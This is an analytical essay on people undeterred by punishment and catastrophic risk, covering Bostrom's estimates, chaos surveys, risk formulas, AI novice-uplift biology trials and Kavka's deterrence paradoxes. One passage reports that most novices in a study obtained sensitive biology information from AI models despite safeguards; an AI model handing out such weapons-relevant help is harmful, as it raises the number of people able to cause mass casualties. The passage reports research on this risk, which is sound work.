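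Linkola's remark matches Bostrom's definition of the apocalyptic residual almost word for word, since he describes a vast number of deaths and accepts his own. Yet he lived to be 87 and never carried out an attack. He may have meant it and never had a button to press, or he may have been a provocative writer who said it because no such button exists. The same doubt applies to every attempt to count these people by asking them what they want.

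### One in a million

Bostrom considers it plausible that the apocalyptic residual makes up more than a millionth of humanity. In a world of about 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000 people. How much harm they could do depends on how many of them have the means to act.

He gives no data for the figure, but argues that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause such destruction, whether from ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Because people's characters and circumstances vary so much, he expects that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of humanity would choose it. He adds that the idea would occur to many more people after the first attack.

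Bostrom also says that his conclusion almost follows from the law of large numbers, a theorem about what happens when a chance is repeated many times. If each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the residual, the total will be very close to 8,000. If the chance is one in a billion, it will be about eight. The theorem gives good reason to think that the number is not zero, but the chance itself has to be estimated some other way.

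Kallenborn and Ackerman use the same argument but reach a much smaller number. Given human diversity and the size of the population, they think it almost certain that "at least a handful" of people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. A handful and 8,000 are both minimums, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict. Bostrom's estimate also covers a different group, people who would each destroy a city, and there are presumably more of them than people who would kill everyone.

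The closest Bostrom's paper comes to evidence is a note on malicious hackers. Some have shut down city services for ransom, and others seem to act from ideology or curiosity. Bostrom says many of the same motives appear in his easy-nukes scenario, but he concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer.

Airline pilots offer another rough comparison. There are a few hundred thousand of them at any time, and each has the means to kill a few hundred people. Over the past half-century, investigators have attributed a handful of airline crashes to a pilot's deliberate act. Even counting everyone who worked as an airline pilot in that period, this is probably more than one in a million, although pilots are screened for mental illness. But these cases mostly look like suicides, or like illness, as in Tokyo. They make it easier to believe that more than one person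 in a million would kill hundreds of strangers at the cost of his own life, but they are little guide to how many would want to end civilization.

### The "Need for Chaos" surveys

Political scientists have asked large numbers of people whether they want to see the social order destroyed. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) developed a questionnaire to explain why some people spread hostile rumours about politicians of every party. They proposed that people who crave status but feel shut out of society may want to bring down the social order in the hope of gaining status in the confusion, a wish they called the Need for Chaos.

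In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues asked 12,250 people in four countries to rate their agreement with seven of the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They ran the survey in December 2018 and January 2019, then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The "High Chaos" group averaged about 6 on every statement, including one about getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. "Rebuilders" agreed more with tearing institutions down and starting again, but scored low on destruction for its own sake.

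| Country | Approximate sample | High Chaos | Rebuilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 5% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 5,100 | 3% | 13% |
| Canada | 1,000 | 10% | 8% |
| Australia | 1,000 | 8% | 11% |

The 5 per cent of Americans in the High Chaos group seemed to Kevin Arceneaux to want mayhem for its own sake. He told Science News, for its article *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, that a second group "want society to start over, but they don't want to hurt people".

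The High Chaos group was about twice as large in Canada and Australia as in the United States and Britain. YouGov ran the American and British surveys, and another company ran the Canadian and Australian ones. The gap may reflect how the companies recruited respondents more than any difference between the countries.

A later American survey produced still higher numbers. In 2022, researchers put six of the statements to 2,001 people for *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* *Appendix for "Who knowingly shares false information online?"* (Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues, 2023) lists the percentages who agreed or strongly agreed. The table below shows them beside the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, of 817 German speakers in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026).

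| Statement (shortened) | Americans agreeing | German speakers' average |
|---|---|---|
| I fantasize about a disaster that wipes out most of humanity, so that a few can start again | 17.4% | 1.60 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 14.5% | 1.48 |
| Let our political institutions all burn | 21.0% | 1.83 |
| We must tear society down and start over | 20.6% | 1.83 |
| I need chaos around me | 15.2% | 1.80 |
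| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 13.6% | 1.41 |

In the German study, more than half of the 817 respondents chose "strongly disagree" for every one of these statements. Three-quarters had an overall score below 2, and the highest score was 5.29, which is lower than the average for the High Chaos group in the English-speaking countries.

That is a striking difference, but the German-speaking sample did not represent the general population. Its members had signed up with an online research platform, two-thirds were men, and they leaned slightly left. Even with a random sample, zero out of 817 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 4 in 1,000, which is thousands of times higher than Bostrom's guess.

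The numbers also depend on how researchers count neutral answers. Columbia Journalism Review reported on early surveys of 5,157 Americans and 1,336 Danes, in which 40 per cent "did not disagree" with letting all political and social institutions burn. That total includes people who chose the middle of the scale and may have had no opinion.

### Suffering at one's own expense

The Need for Chaos statements do not mention any harm to the respondent, but one statement in another questionnaire does. It expresses a wish to make some people suffer, even if that meant joining them in hell. The psychologist Morten Moshagen and his colleagues developed the 16-statement questionnaire to measure the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own ends in ways that harm others, or even to harm others for the sake of it, while finding justifications for it.

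Of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, 6.4 per cent strongly agreed with that statement and another 10.3 per cent agreed. In the same data, about a fifth said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would get two.

No punishment could deter a person who sincerely agreed with the first statement, because hell is the worst punishment anyone has imagined. But the statement is about "some people", and a respondent may have been thinking of a violent former partner or a war criminal. Most people who hate someone that much have no wish to harm strangers. Probably few of those who agreed seriously pictured an eternity of torture, either.

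Bertrams and Krispenz found a correlation of 0.46 between the two questionnaires, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match. People who want to see society destroyed tend to be more callous than others, but many people score higher on one questionnaire than on the other.

### Why so few of those who agree would act

If 14.5 per cent of American adults, well over 30 million people, truly wanted society burned to the ground and were ready to help, the country would look very different.

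Some people answer survey questions carelessly or as a joke. In the same 2022 survey, 7.2 per cent of respondents said they used 8kun, an obscure message board, at least several times a week to follow current events. That share of American adults would be more than 18 million people, which is very hard to believe. In their own data, Arceneaux and colleagues found a group, making up 15 to 21 per cent of each sample, who stayed near the middle of the scale on every statement. In the United States and Britain, members of this group tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously.

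A few careless answers are harmless when researchers want to know whether 40 or 45 per cent of voters support a policy, but they make a survey useless for counting something very rare. Suppose that one person in a million is in the residual and answers honestly, and that 1 per cent of everyone else gives the same answer by mistake or for fun. A survey of a million people would then record one real case and about 10,000 false ones.

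Agreeing with any of the seven original statements also raises the score, so a person who tends to agree with whatever he reads will get a high one. Petersen and colleagues later added two statements in favour of order to deal with this. In the German data, answers to those two were only weakly related to answers to the rest, and Bertrams and Krispenz concluded that the two statements probably measure something else.

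The high scorers' survey answers may be especially unreliable. In the misinformation study, people with a greater Need for Chaos were more likely to say that they shared political information they believed to be false, and someone who enjoys misleading strangers online may also enjoy misleading a pollster.

Even sincere agreement may not mean much, because the fantasy about a disaster requires no action or sacrifice from the respondent. Nature does the killing, and he probably imagines himself among the survivors. In PsyPost (2022), the researchers said that a considerable fraction of the roughly 20 per cent who score high imagine rebuilding institutions without violence.

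The moods behind the answers also change. Bertrams and Krispenz repeated the questionnaire with most of their respondents about three weeks later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but many people's scores could still have risen or fallen in that time.

The same study did find that people with a higher Need for Chaos were more willing to justify political violence (a correlation of 0.48) and to say that they might support or take part in it (0.35). So the questionnaire measures something real about people's attitudes. But the study only compared answers with other answers, and did not follow respondents to see what they did. None of the statements is about what someone would do if he were certain to be caught, which is the question that matters for deterrence.

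Surveys could also miss people who are planning a massacre, because they have strong reasons to deny it and may not answer at all. If the rate is one in a million, a random sample of 12,250 people has only about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person. Researchers would need to question about 3 million people to have a 95 per cent chance.

Bostrom's guess would be right about the United States if only one in 50,000 members of the High Chaos group belonged to the residual. That does not seem implausible, but neither does one in 50 million, and the surveys give no basis for choosing between them. One can say with confidence only that the residual is much smaller than the percentages in the tables and almost certainly larger than zero.

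### Why the danger may still be very small

Suppose there are 8,000 such people. Kallenborn and Ackerman have a good explanation for why the world has survived them so far. Causing harm on this scale is much harder for one person than for a group, and the members of a group usually all need to want the same thing.

People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and excitement. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that such reasons would often lead someone to accept the death of everyone, including the relatives or lovers for whose sake he joined. That leaves shared ideology, but few ideologies call for everyone to die. A nationalist, for example, wants his nation to survive. Even the groups that come closest usually make an exception for themselves. RISE, a small radical environmental group in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity so that its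 own members could repopulate the Earth. It therefore couldn't use attacks that would make the planet uninhabitable for people.

Finding partners is difficult too. If one person in a million shares the wish, someone who knows 1,000 people has about a one-in-1,000 chance of knowing anyone else who does. To search more widely, he has to reveal his plan to strangers, most of whom would be horrified and some of whom would call the police.

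The threat of punishment can also work against a group whose leader is willing to die. It may not affect the leader, but it can sway the least committed member, who can save himself by informing on the others. Aum's attackers, who fled the trains, may have included people who could be swayed this way.

Aum is otherwise the best evidence for the argument, because it had a devoted membership, a leader with an apocalyptic goal and years to pursue it, yet its attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of such groups have vastly exceeded their abilities, and they call the risk that terrorists will destroy humanity or civilization "extremely low" for the near to medium term.

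The argument has some weak points. A leader does not have to tell his followers what they are working towards, and Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves note that cults often use social coercion. The internet also makes it easier for people with very rare beliefs to meet. After the Palm Springs bombing, prosecutors charged a second man, who they said had met the bomber in online forums, shared his views and supplied him with materials. He died in custody before trial. The alleged collaboration involved only two people, far short of an organisation like Aum.

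Kallenborn and Ackerman also say that a few people with modest skills could sabotage an effort to prevent some other catastrophe, such as a space mission to deflect an asteroid. Sabotaging such a mission could be disastrous only if an asteroid were already on its way and nobody had time to launch a second mission.

Bostrom gives less weight to the need for a group. He imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions. He thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years after such a discovery. He points out that Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

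Most of this disagreement is about technology. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that some individuals want to destroy the world. Their reassurance is based on the skill, money and cooperation an attack currently requires, and they name artificial intelligence and rapid prototyping among the advances that could lower those barriers considerably.

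## How a tiny fraction becomes a likely catastrophe

Bostrom guesses that roughly one person in a million is undeterrable. How much danger such a small fraction poses depends on M, the number of people with the means to cause a catastrophe, and q, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Let r be the fraction of people with the means who are undeterrable and would try.

### The chance of at least one success

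For one person with the means, about whom nothing else is known, the chance that he would both try and succeed is rq. If r is one in a million and q is 10 per cent, that is one in ten million. The chance that he does not cause a catastrophe is 1 − rq, which is very nearly 1.

The world escapes only if the same is true of everyone else with the means. If these people act independently, their chances multiply, so the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − rq)^M. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

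1 − (1 − rq)^M

When rq is tiny, 1 − rq is almost exactly e^(−rq), where e is about 2.718, and the expression simplifies to:

1 − e^(−Mrq)

The product Mrq is the expected number of successes, meaning the average if the same situation played out many times. The table keeps r at one in a million and q at 10 per cent, and changes only M.

| People with the means (M) | Expected attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
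|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

The danger grows from the top row to the bottom because more people have the technology, not because they are more violent. Even 100 million people is only a little over 1 per cent of the world's population.

### Deterrence that works on almost everyone

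Suppose that 100 million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that one in a thousand would try if there were no threat of punishment. That makes 100,000 attempts and, if each has a 10 per cent chance of success, about 10,000 successes. Now suppose the threat of punishment reduces that fraction to one in a million. There would still be 100 attempts and about ten successes.

The threat has deterred 99.9 per cent of would-be attackers, a far higher rate than any police force has achieved with burglary. Yet the chance of at least one successful attack is still 99.995 per cent.

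If car thefts fall a thousandfold, so do the losses, because each theft adds to the total. But if one success is enough to end civilization, the other 9,999 add no further loss, and preventing only those gains nothing. To cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent, the expected number of successes would have to fall to 0.01, which requires an r of one in a billion. That is a tenth of a person among 100 million, so deterrence would probably have to work on every one of them.

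The conclusion is much weaker if each success destroys only one city. Ten ruined cities would be among the worst disasters in history, but 10,000 would leave hardly any standing. The same imperfect deterrence might therefore save civilization by reducing the losses from 10,000 cities to ten.

### When attackers are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but real attackers might all face the same obstacle. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain kind of weapon can work, and q is 10 per cent because there is a one in ten chance that it works for everyone who builds it and otherwise it works for no one. With 100 attackers, the expected number of successes is still ten, but the chance of at least one success is only 10 per cent, because the attackers all succeed or all fail together. A defence that stops every attacker, such as a vaccine given in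 advance, has a similar effect. But if somebody finds a way round the obstacle and publishes it, everyone can lose the protection at once.

Copycats usually make a catastrophe more likely. In the third row of the table, about ten people make an attempt. If each of those attempts that failed led one more person to try, the chance of at least one success would rise from 63 to about 85 per cent. Copycats of a successful attack add to the danger only if civilization survives that attack.

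Uncertainty about r works like a shared obstacle. Suppose M is 100 million, and r is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The chance of catastrophe is 99.995 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second, so overall it is about 50 per cent. Averaging the two values of r before applying the formula would give more than 99 per cent. Nobody knows r to within a factor of a thousand, so the bottom row of the table overstates how confident anyone should be.

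### Why halving the number of attackers may achieve little

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly reduce the danger from it by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology would be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

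His threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, is about 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take some 1,200 successful attackers if each killed a million people, 12 if each killed a hundred million, and only one at the top of the range. The number required could therefore lie anywhere across about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with each order equally likely, a distribution statisticians call a log-uniform prior.

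Suppose the residual contains 1,000 people with the means. Civilization falls if destroying it takes 1,000 people or fewer, and the prior divides that risk equally between three bands, 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. Halving the residual to 500 saves civilization only if the number required lies between 500 and 1,000. That range covers 0.30 of an order of magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of 2, so it contains 0.30 ÷ 3, or 10 per cent, of the risk. If the prior covered six orders of magnitude, the share would be 0.30 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent. Bostrom gives both percentages but not this arithmetic, which reproduces them. For a residual of 8,000 people, one in a million of the world's population, halving removes about 8 per cent of the risk.

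Under the same prior, much larger reductions remove more of the risk. The deterrence that cut successes from 10,000 to ten removed three of the four orders of magnitude, so it would remove three-quarters of the risk if the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to 10,000.

Bostrom's estimate also assumes a technology that average people can use. Halving r lowers the risk much more when very few people have the means. In the second row of the table, where M is 1 million and a single success is enough, halving r cuts the chance of catastrophe from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. In the fourth row, the chance falls only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. A programme that turns people away from violence would therefore do the most good before the technology spreads.

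### A model with a clock

So far we have assumed that each person has one chance to attack. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos gave people a new chance every year. He wanted to know how long a civilization could expect to last once many of its members could destroy it, and whether this might explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations.

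His model has two inputs. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is each one's chance of using it in a given year, whether from hatred, illness or incompetence. The chance of surviving for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). This is the earlier formula for the chance that nobody succeeds, with E replacing M, P replacing rq, and the risk repeated each year. Setting the chance of survival to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

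Sotos put the current value of E at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high it might go, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, some 180,000 of them on at least five papers. He reasoned that these people might be able to exploit a genetic technique that could end civilization, if somebody discovered one.

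The first and last rows below use Sotos's own example values, and the middle two apply his formula to other combinations.

| People with the means (E) | Yearly chance that each uses them (P) | Median survival | Time until the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 700 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 7 years | 5 weeks |
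| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 700 years | 10 years |

Sotos thought governments should plan by something like the last column, because a median of 700 years sounds comfortable even though it means a 1 per cent chance of the end within ten years. New defences against disease can easily take a decade to develop. He also showed that growth in E shortens these times considerably. If E rises by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

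In his most worrying example, Sotos imagined hospitals around the world employing a million people who design viruses every working day to treat individual cancer patients. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent over ten years would require each of them to have a yearly P of less than one in a billion, which he thought might be impossible "given human nature".

The weakest part of the model is P, for which Sotos had no data. Survival time is inversely proportional to P, so if his guess is a thousand times too high, the civilization lasts a thousand times longer than the model predicts. The number of authors is also a poor measure of E. Someone may appear on five genetics papers because he did the statistics, and Sotos conceded that far fewer people engineer organisms. By his definition, E includes only those who could both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale.

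The model also assumes that the weapon never fails. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that natural barriers and the human response make it hard for any disease to wipe out humanity. Sotos cautions against relying on better defences, because there may be a great many possible attacks, each needing its own remedy, and a remedy protects nobody until doctors have distributed it. That is a good reason to expect E to stay above zero, but it does not show that any single attack would end civilization.

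Sotos says his survival times are the best case for any given average P. This is true if P varies from person to person, because the few people with an unusually high P bring the end closer. But uncertainty about everyone's P at once makes long survival more likely than the average suggests, as uncertainty about r does, so in that case the claim is false.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, has long worried about the same problem. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote his description of "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality, or even a mistake, could kill everyone.

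In 2017 Martin Rees bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause at least a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In the *Spectator*, the science writer Matt Ridley quotes Rees's reasoning that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions" of people able to cause a biological catastrophe. Rees feared organised terrorists, but also individuals with the mentality of people who write computer viruses.

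Covid-19 began before the deadline of Rees's wager with Pinker and caused far more than a million casualties. Rees had won if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but not if it came from an animal. The two had still not settled the wager in June 2021, when Rees (2021) wrote about it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*.

In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that he and Rees had not written precise rules because neither had expected the cause to be so ambiguous. In 2022 they agreed to settle the bet using a question from the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The question resolved as "No", and Pinker won.

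Ridley, who thinks Rees deserved to win, complained that most of the agencies were never going to express a view. Pinker told Ridley he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so by his own estimate Pinker probably should have lost. Pinker agreed in his letter that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question.

The bet provides very little evidence about undeterrable people. Rees could have won because of a laboratory accident, which can happen without anyone wishing to kill, so even a clear victory for him would not have shown that r was high. The absence of a vast biological attack between 2017 and 2020 is weak evidence that r is low. Even thirty years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, and that evidence would come from a world with the old value of M.

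### Ability and motive

If Rees was right that thousands of people could already cause such a catastrophe, it is surprising that none has tried. He may have overestimated how many could do it, or the people with the ability may rarely have the motive.

The fraction r should be lower among trained biologists than in the general population. Learning to engineer a virus takes years of study, during which teachers and colleagues get to know the student. It usually leads to a career that he would be sorry to lose if he were punished. Someone who is consumed by hatred, or who wants to die, is also less likely to finish the training.

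AI could weaken this protection by giving the ability to people who never went through the training. Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* centers its account of biological risk on the changing relation between motive and ability. He published it on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

An example with invented numbers shows why this is worse than an increase in M alone. Suppose that a million trained people have the means, that r, the fraction who are undeterrable and would try, is one in 100 million, and that q is 10 per cent. The expected number of successes is 0.001, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 100 million ordinary people, and q stays the same. Among them r is one in a million, because the need for training no longer keeps the most dangerous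 people out. M and r have each grown a hundredfold, so the expected number of successes has grown ten-thousandfold, to ten.

Training has never kept out everyone whom the threat of punishment fails to deter. The Germanwings co-pilot had years of training. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government anthrax researcher, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

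The ability to engineer organisms was also spreading before chatbots became a concern. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe an annual competition in which hundreds of teams of school pupils and undergraduates engineer organisms. The winners do work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have done a few years earlier. Experts disagree about how much this matters for weapons. Some point to persistent technical obstacles, while a US National Academies study found that people could eventually overcome most or all of the bottlenecks.

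### What AI adds for a beginner

By early 2025, AI was very good at answering questions about biology. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. But M includes only people who could do the work, which is different from answering questions about it.

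That trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest so far to test beginners in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless one. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The others had the internet but no AI.

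Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

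The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Its planners had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results do make a very large effect from those models unlikely. If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 2.6, the top of the plausible range, the 9.5 per cent chance in the second row of the first table would rise to 23 per cent.

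The success of five people without AI is worrying for a different reason, because it suggests that years of training are not always necessary. But the researchers gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, tested the steps separately and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project.

A study of computer-based work had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had worked without AI. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive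 information from the models despite the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more and more people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt serious misuse.

Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the gap probably comes from the work being tested rather than the models. In the laboratory trial, both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. AI had increased the number of people who could plan an experiment much more than the number who could carry one out.

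*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, interprets the evidence similarly. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, AI will first increase M among biology graduates, who have had at least part of the training that keeps r low. The review also describes AI systems that plan and run physical experiments themselves. If such systems became widely available, poor laboratory skills would no longer stop an attacker.

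Much stronger models have replaced the ones in both studies, and some of the evidence about the newer models comes from their makers. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in 2025, partly because its own trials had found that the model noticeably helped novices with plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model, and it did not significantly raise the number who finished. Anthropic acted as a precaution, on evidence about plans, without measuring how many more people could carry them out.

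The same limit applies to a trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection, an AI developer, had a small number of novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and nobody did any laboratory work. It compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. This comparison is a sensible way to judge whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it does not measure how far AI as a whole has increased M, because two models could be equally helpful and both very dangerous. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

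AI might increase beginners' success by more than it increases the overall danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The smaller increase makes sense if much of the existing risk comes from laboratory accidents and from people who already have the skills. But specialists and experienced forecasters had overestimated how many novices would finish the original trial, with or without AI, so their figure for outbreaks is a rough guide at best.

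## What punishment loses when the harm cannot be undone

A court sentences a burglar after the burglary is over, so most of the benefits of imprisoning him come later. He cannot break into houses while he is in prison, and other people who hear about his sentence may decide against burglary. The investigation shows the police how he got in, and the court may order him to pay for what he took. An attack that devastates a society removes some of these benefits, and how many depends on the scale of the attack.

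### What a sentence can still do after a catastrophe

Punishment first loses its ability to compensate victims. No court could collect the cost of a ruined city from the attacker, and money cannot compensate the dead. If most of the country is unharmed, taxpayers can support the survivors, but they can do so whether or not the police find the attacker. In a larger disaster, the taxpayers are victims too. Tan (2026) considers the extreme case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a study of the race to build advanced AI. A liability that falls due only when humanity has perished is useless, because nobody would be alive to pay it.

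Locking up the attacker is still useful if he could attack again. In the easy-nukes story, a man who has destroyed one city with glass and a battery could destroy another a week later, so the survivors have far more reason to imprison him than a burglar. Imprisoning him helps much less if he has released a contagious disease, which will go on spreading without him, and not at all if he died in the attack.

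Punishing the attacker can still warn other people if there are courts to do it. If an attack killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, more than 6 billion people would still be alive, and some of them might be able to carry out a similar attack. Seeing the attacker punished could deter the extortionists among them, but not anyone who admired him and was ready to accept the same punishment.

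The lessons of an attack outlast the other benefits of punishment. Even if the attacker is dead, people can work out how the attack happened and try to prevent the next one, as French investigators did after the Germanwings crash. But those lessons come from the investigation, and punishing someone adds little to them.

### Why halving the rate is enough for burglary

A police chief who halves the number of burglaries has done very well, because half as many families lose their belongings. She can also learn from the remaining burglaries which streets and locks need attention. If a new patrol scheme achieves nothing, she will see that in the figures within a year or two and can try something else.

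Suppose an act that would end a civilization has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Halving that chance is well worth doing, but it lowers the probability of the act happening within a century only from 87 to 63 per cent.

The officials responsible would also struggle to tell whether they had halved the rate of catastrophes. The chance of ten years without one would be 82 per cent at the old rate and 90 per cent at the new rate, so a quiet decade is likely whether or not the policy works.

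Society can learn from failed attacks. If an attack fails and the police arrest the attacker, society survives to imprison him, warn others and close the gap he used. If the police can discover attempts and preparations, punishing them can therefore achieve more than punishing the completed act.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A government that threatens burglars with prison has a reason to carry out the threat, because punishing one burglar helps deter others. That reason is weaker if an attack leaves little future to protect, so a potential attacker may doubt that anyone would retaliate.

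Doubt that the punishment would be carried out seems misplaced if the attacker is one person who survives. A trial is a small burden compared with the loss of a city, it harms no bystanders, and the survivors would surely demand it. The doubt is much more serious between states, because a punishment on the scale of the attack would kill millions of people who had no part in it.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a nation whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But its leaders know that if a surprise attack destroyed their country, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the whole world's recovery, and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race. They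 would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka argued that the leaders would nevertheless be right to form the intention to retaliate. This conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend to do wrong. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly a better person because the neighbour happens to stay polite. But an ordinary intention matters mainly because of the act it leads to, whereas the intention to retaliate itself deters the rival, and the leaders want to have it so that they will never need to act on it.

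A rational and morally good leader could not intend to retaliate. A rational person intends to do what he thinks he will have reason to do. He may promise himself that he will retaliate, but he already knows that when the time comes, the reasons against it will be conclusive. Only someone who cared more about revenge than about innocent lives could sincerely intend it.

A good leader might therefore be right to corrupt himself by going through a process he expects to make him vengeful. Kavka compared three leaders in this position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, a second succeeds in corrupting himself, and a third sincerely tries but is too good to manage it. Kavka thought people would be inclined to admire the third.

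The rival's leaders can follow the same reasoning. If they think their opponents are sane and decent, they have reason to expect no retaliation, and the threat may not deter them.

### Replies to Kavka

Some philosophers deny that it could be right to form the intention. Anthony Kenny held that a nation must not even intend a massacre. Others argue that carrying out the threat would be right. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, it is rational to do what the policy requires. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, argued similarly that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

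Ten years later, Gauthier gave up his earlier view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He now argued that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that he would have been better off without it, and he cannot rationally ignore this. It can still be rational to carry out the threat if it belongs to a wider policy that has left him better off overall. For example, a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money in one price war but still have reason to fight it. But no past successes could make up for carrying out an "apocalyptic threat", Gauthier's term for one that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. He concluded that a rational person cannot sincerely make such a threat.

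Criminal courts are in much the same position as the firm. Each prison sentence costs money and doesn't undo the crime, but the practice of sentencing deters crime over thousands of cases. If a nation has threatened to answer its own destruction with another massacre, carrying out the threat can't bring it a similar benefit, because it will face no later attacks to deter.

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, accepts that retaliation would be irrational but argues that fully rational people can still form the intention to retaliate. If he is right, good leaders need not corrupt themselves to form it, though they would still have to convince the rival that they had.

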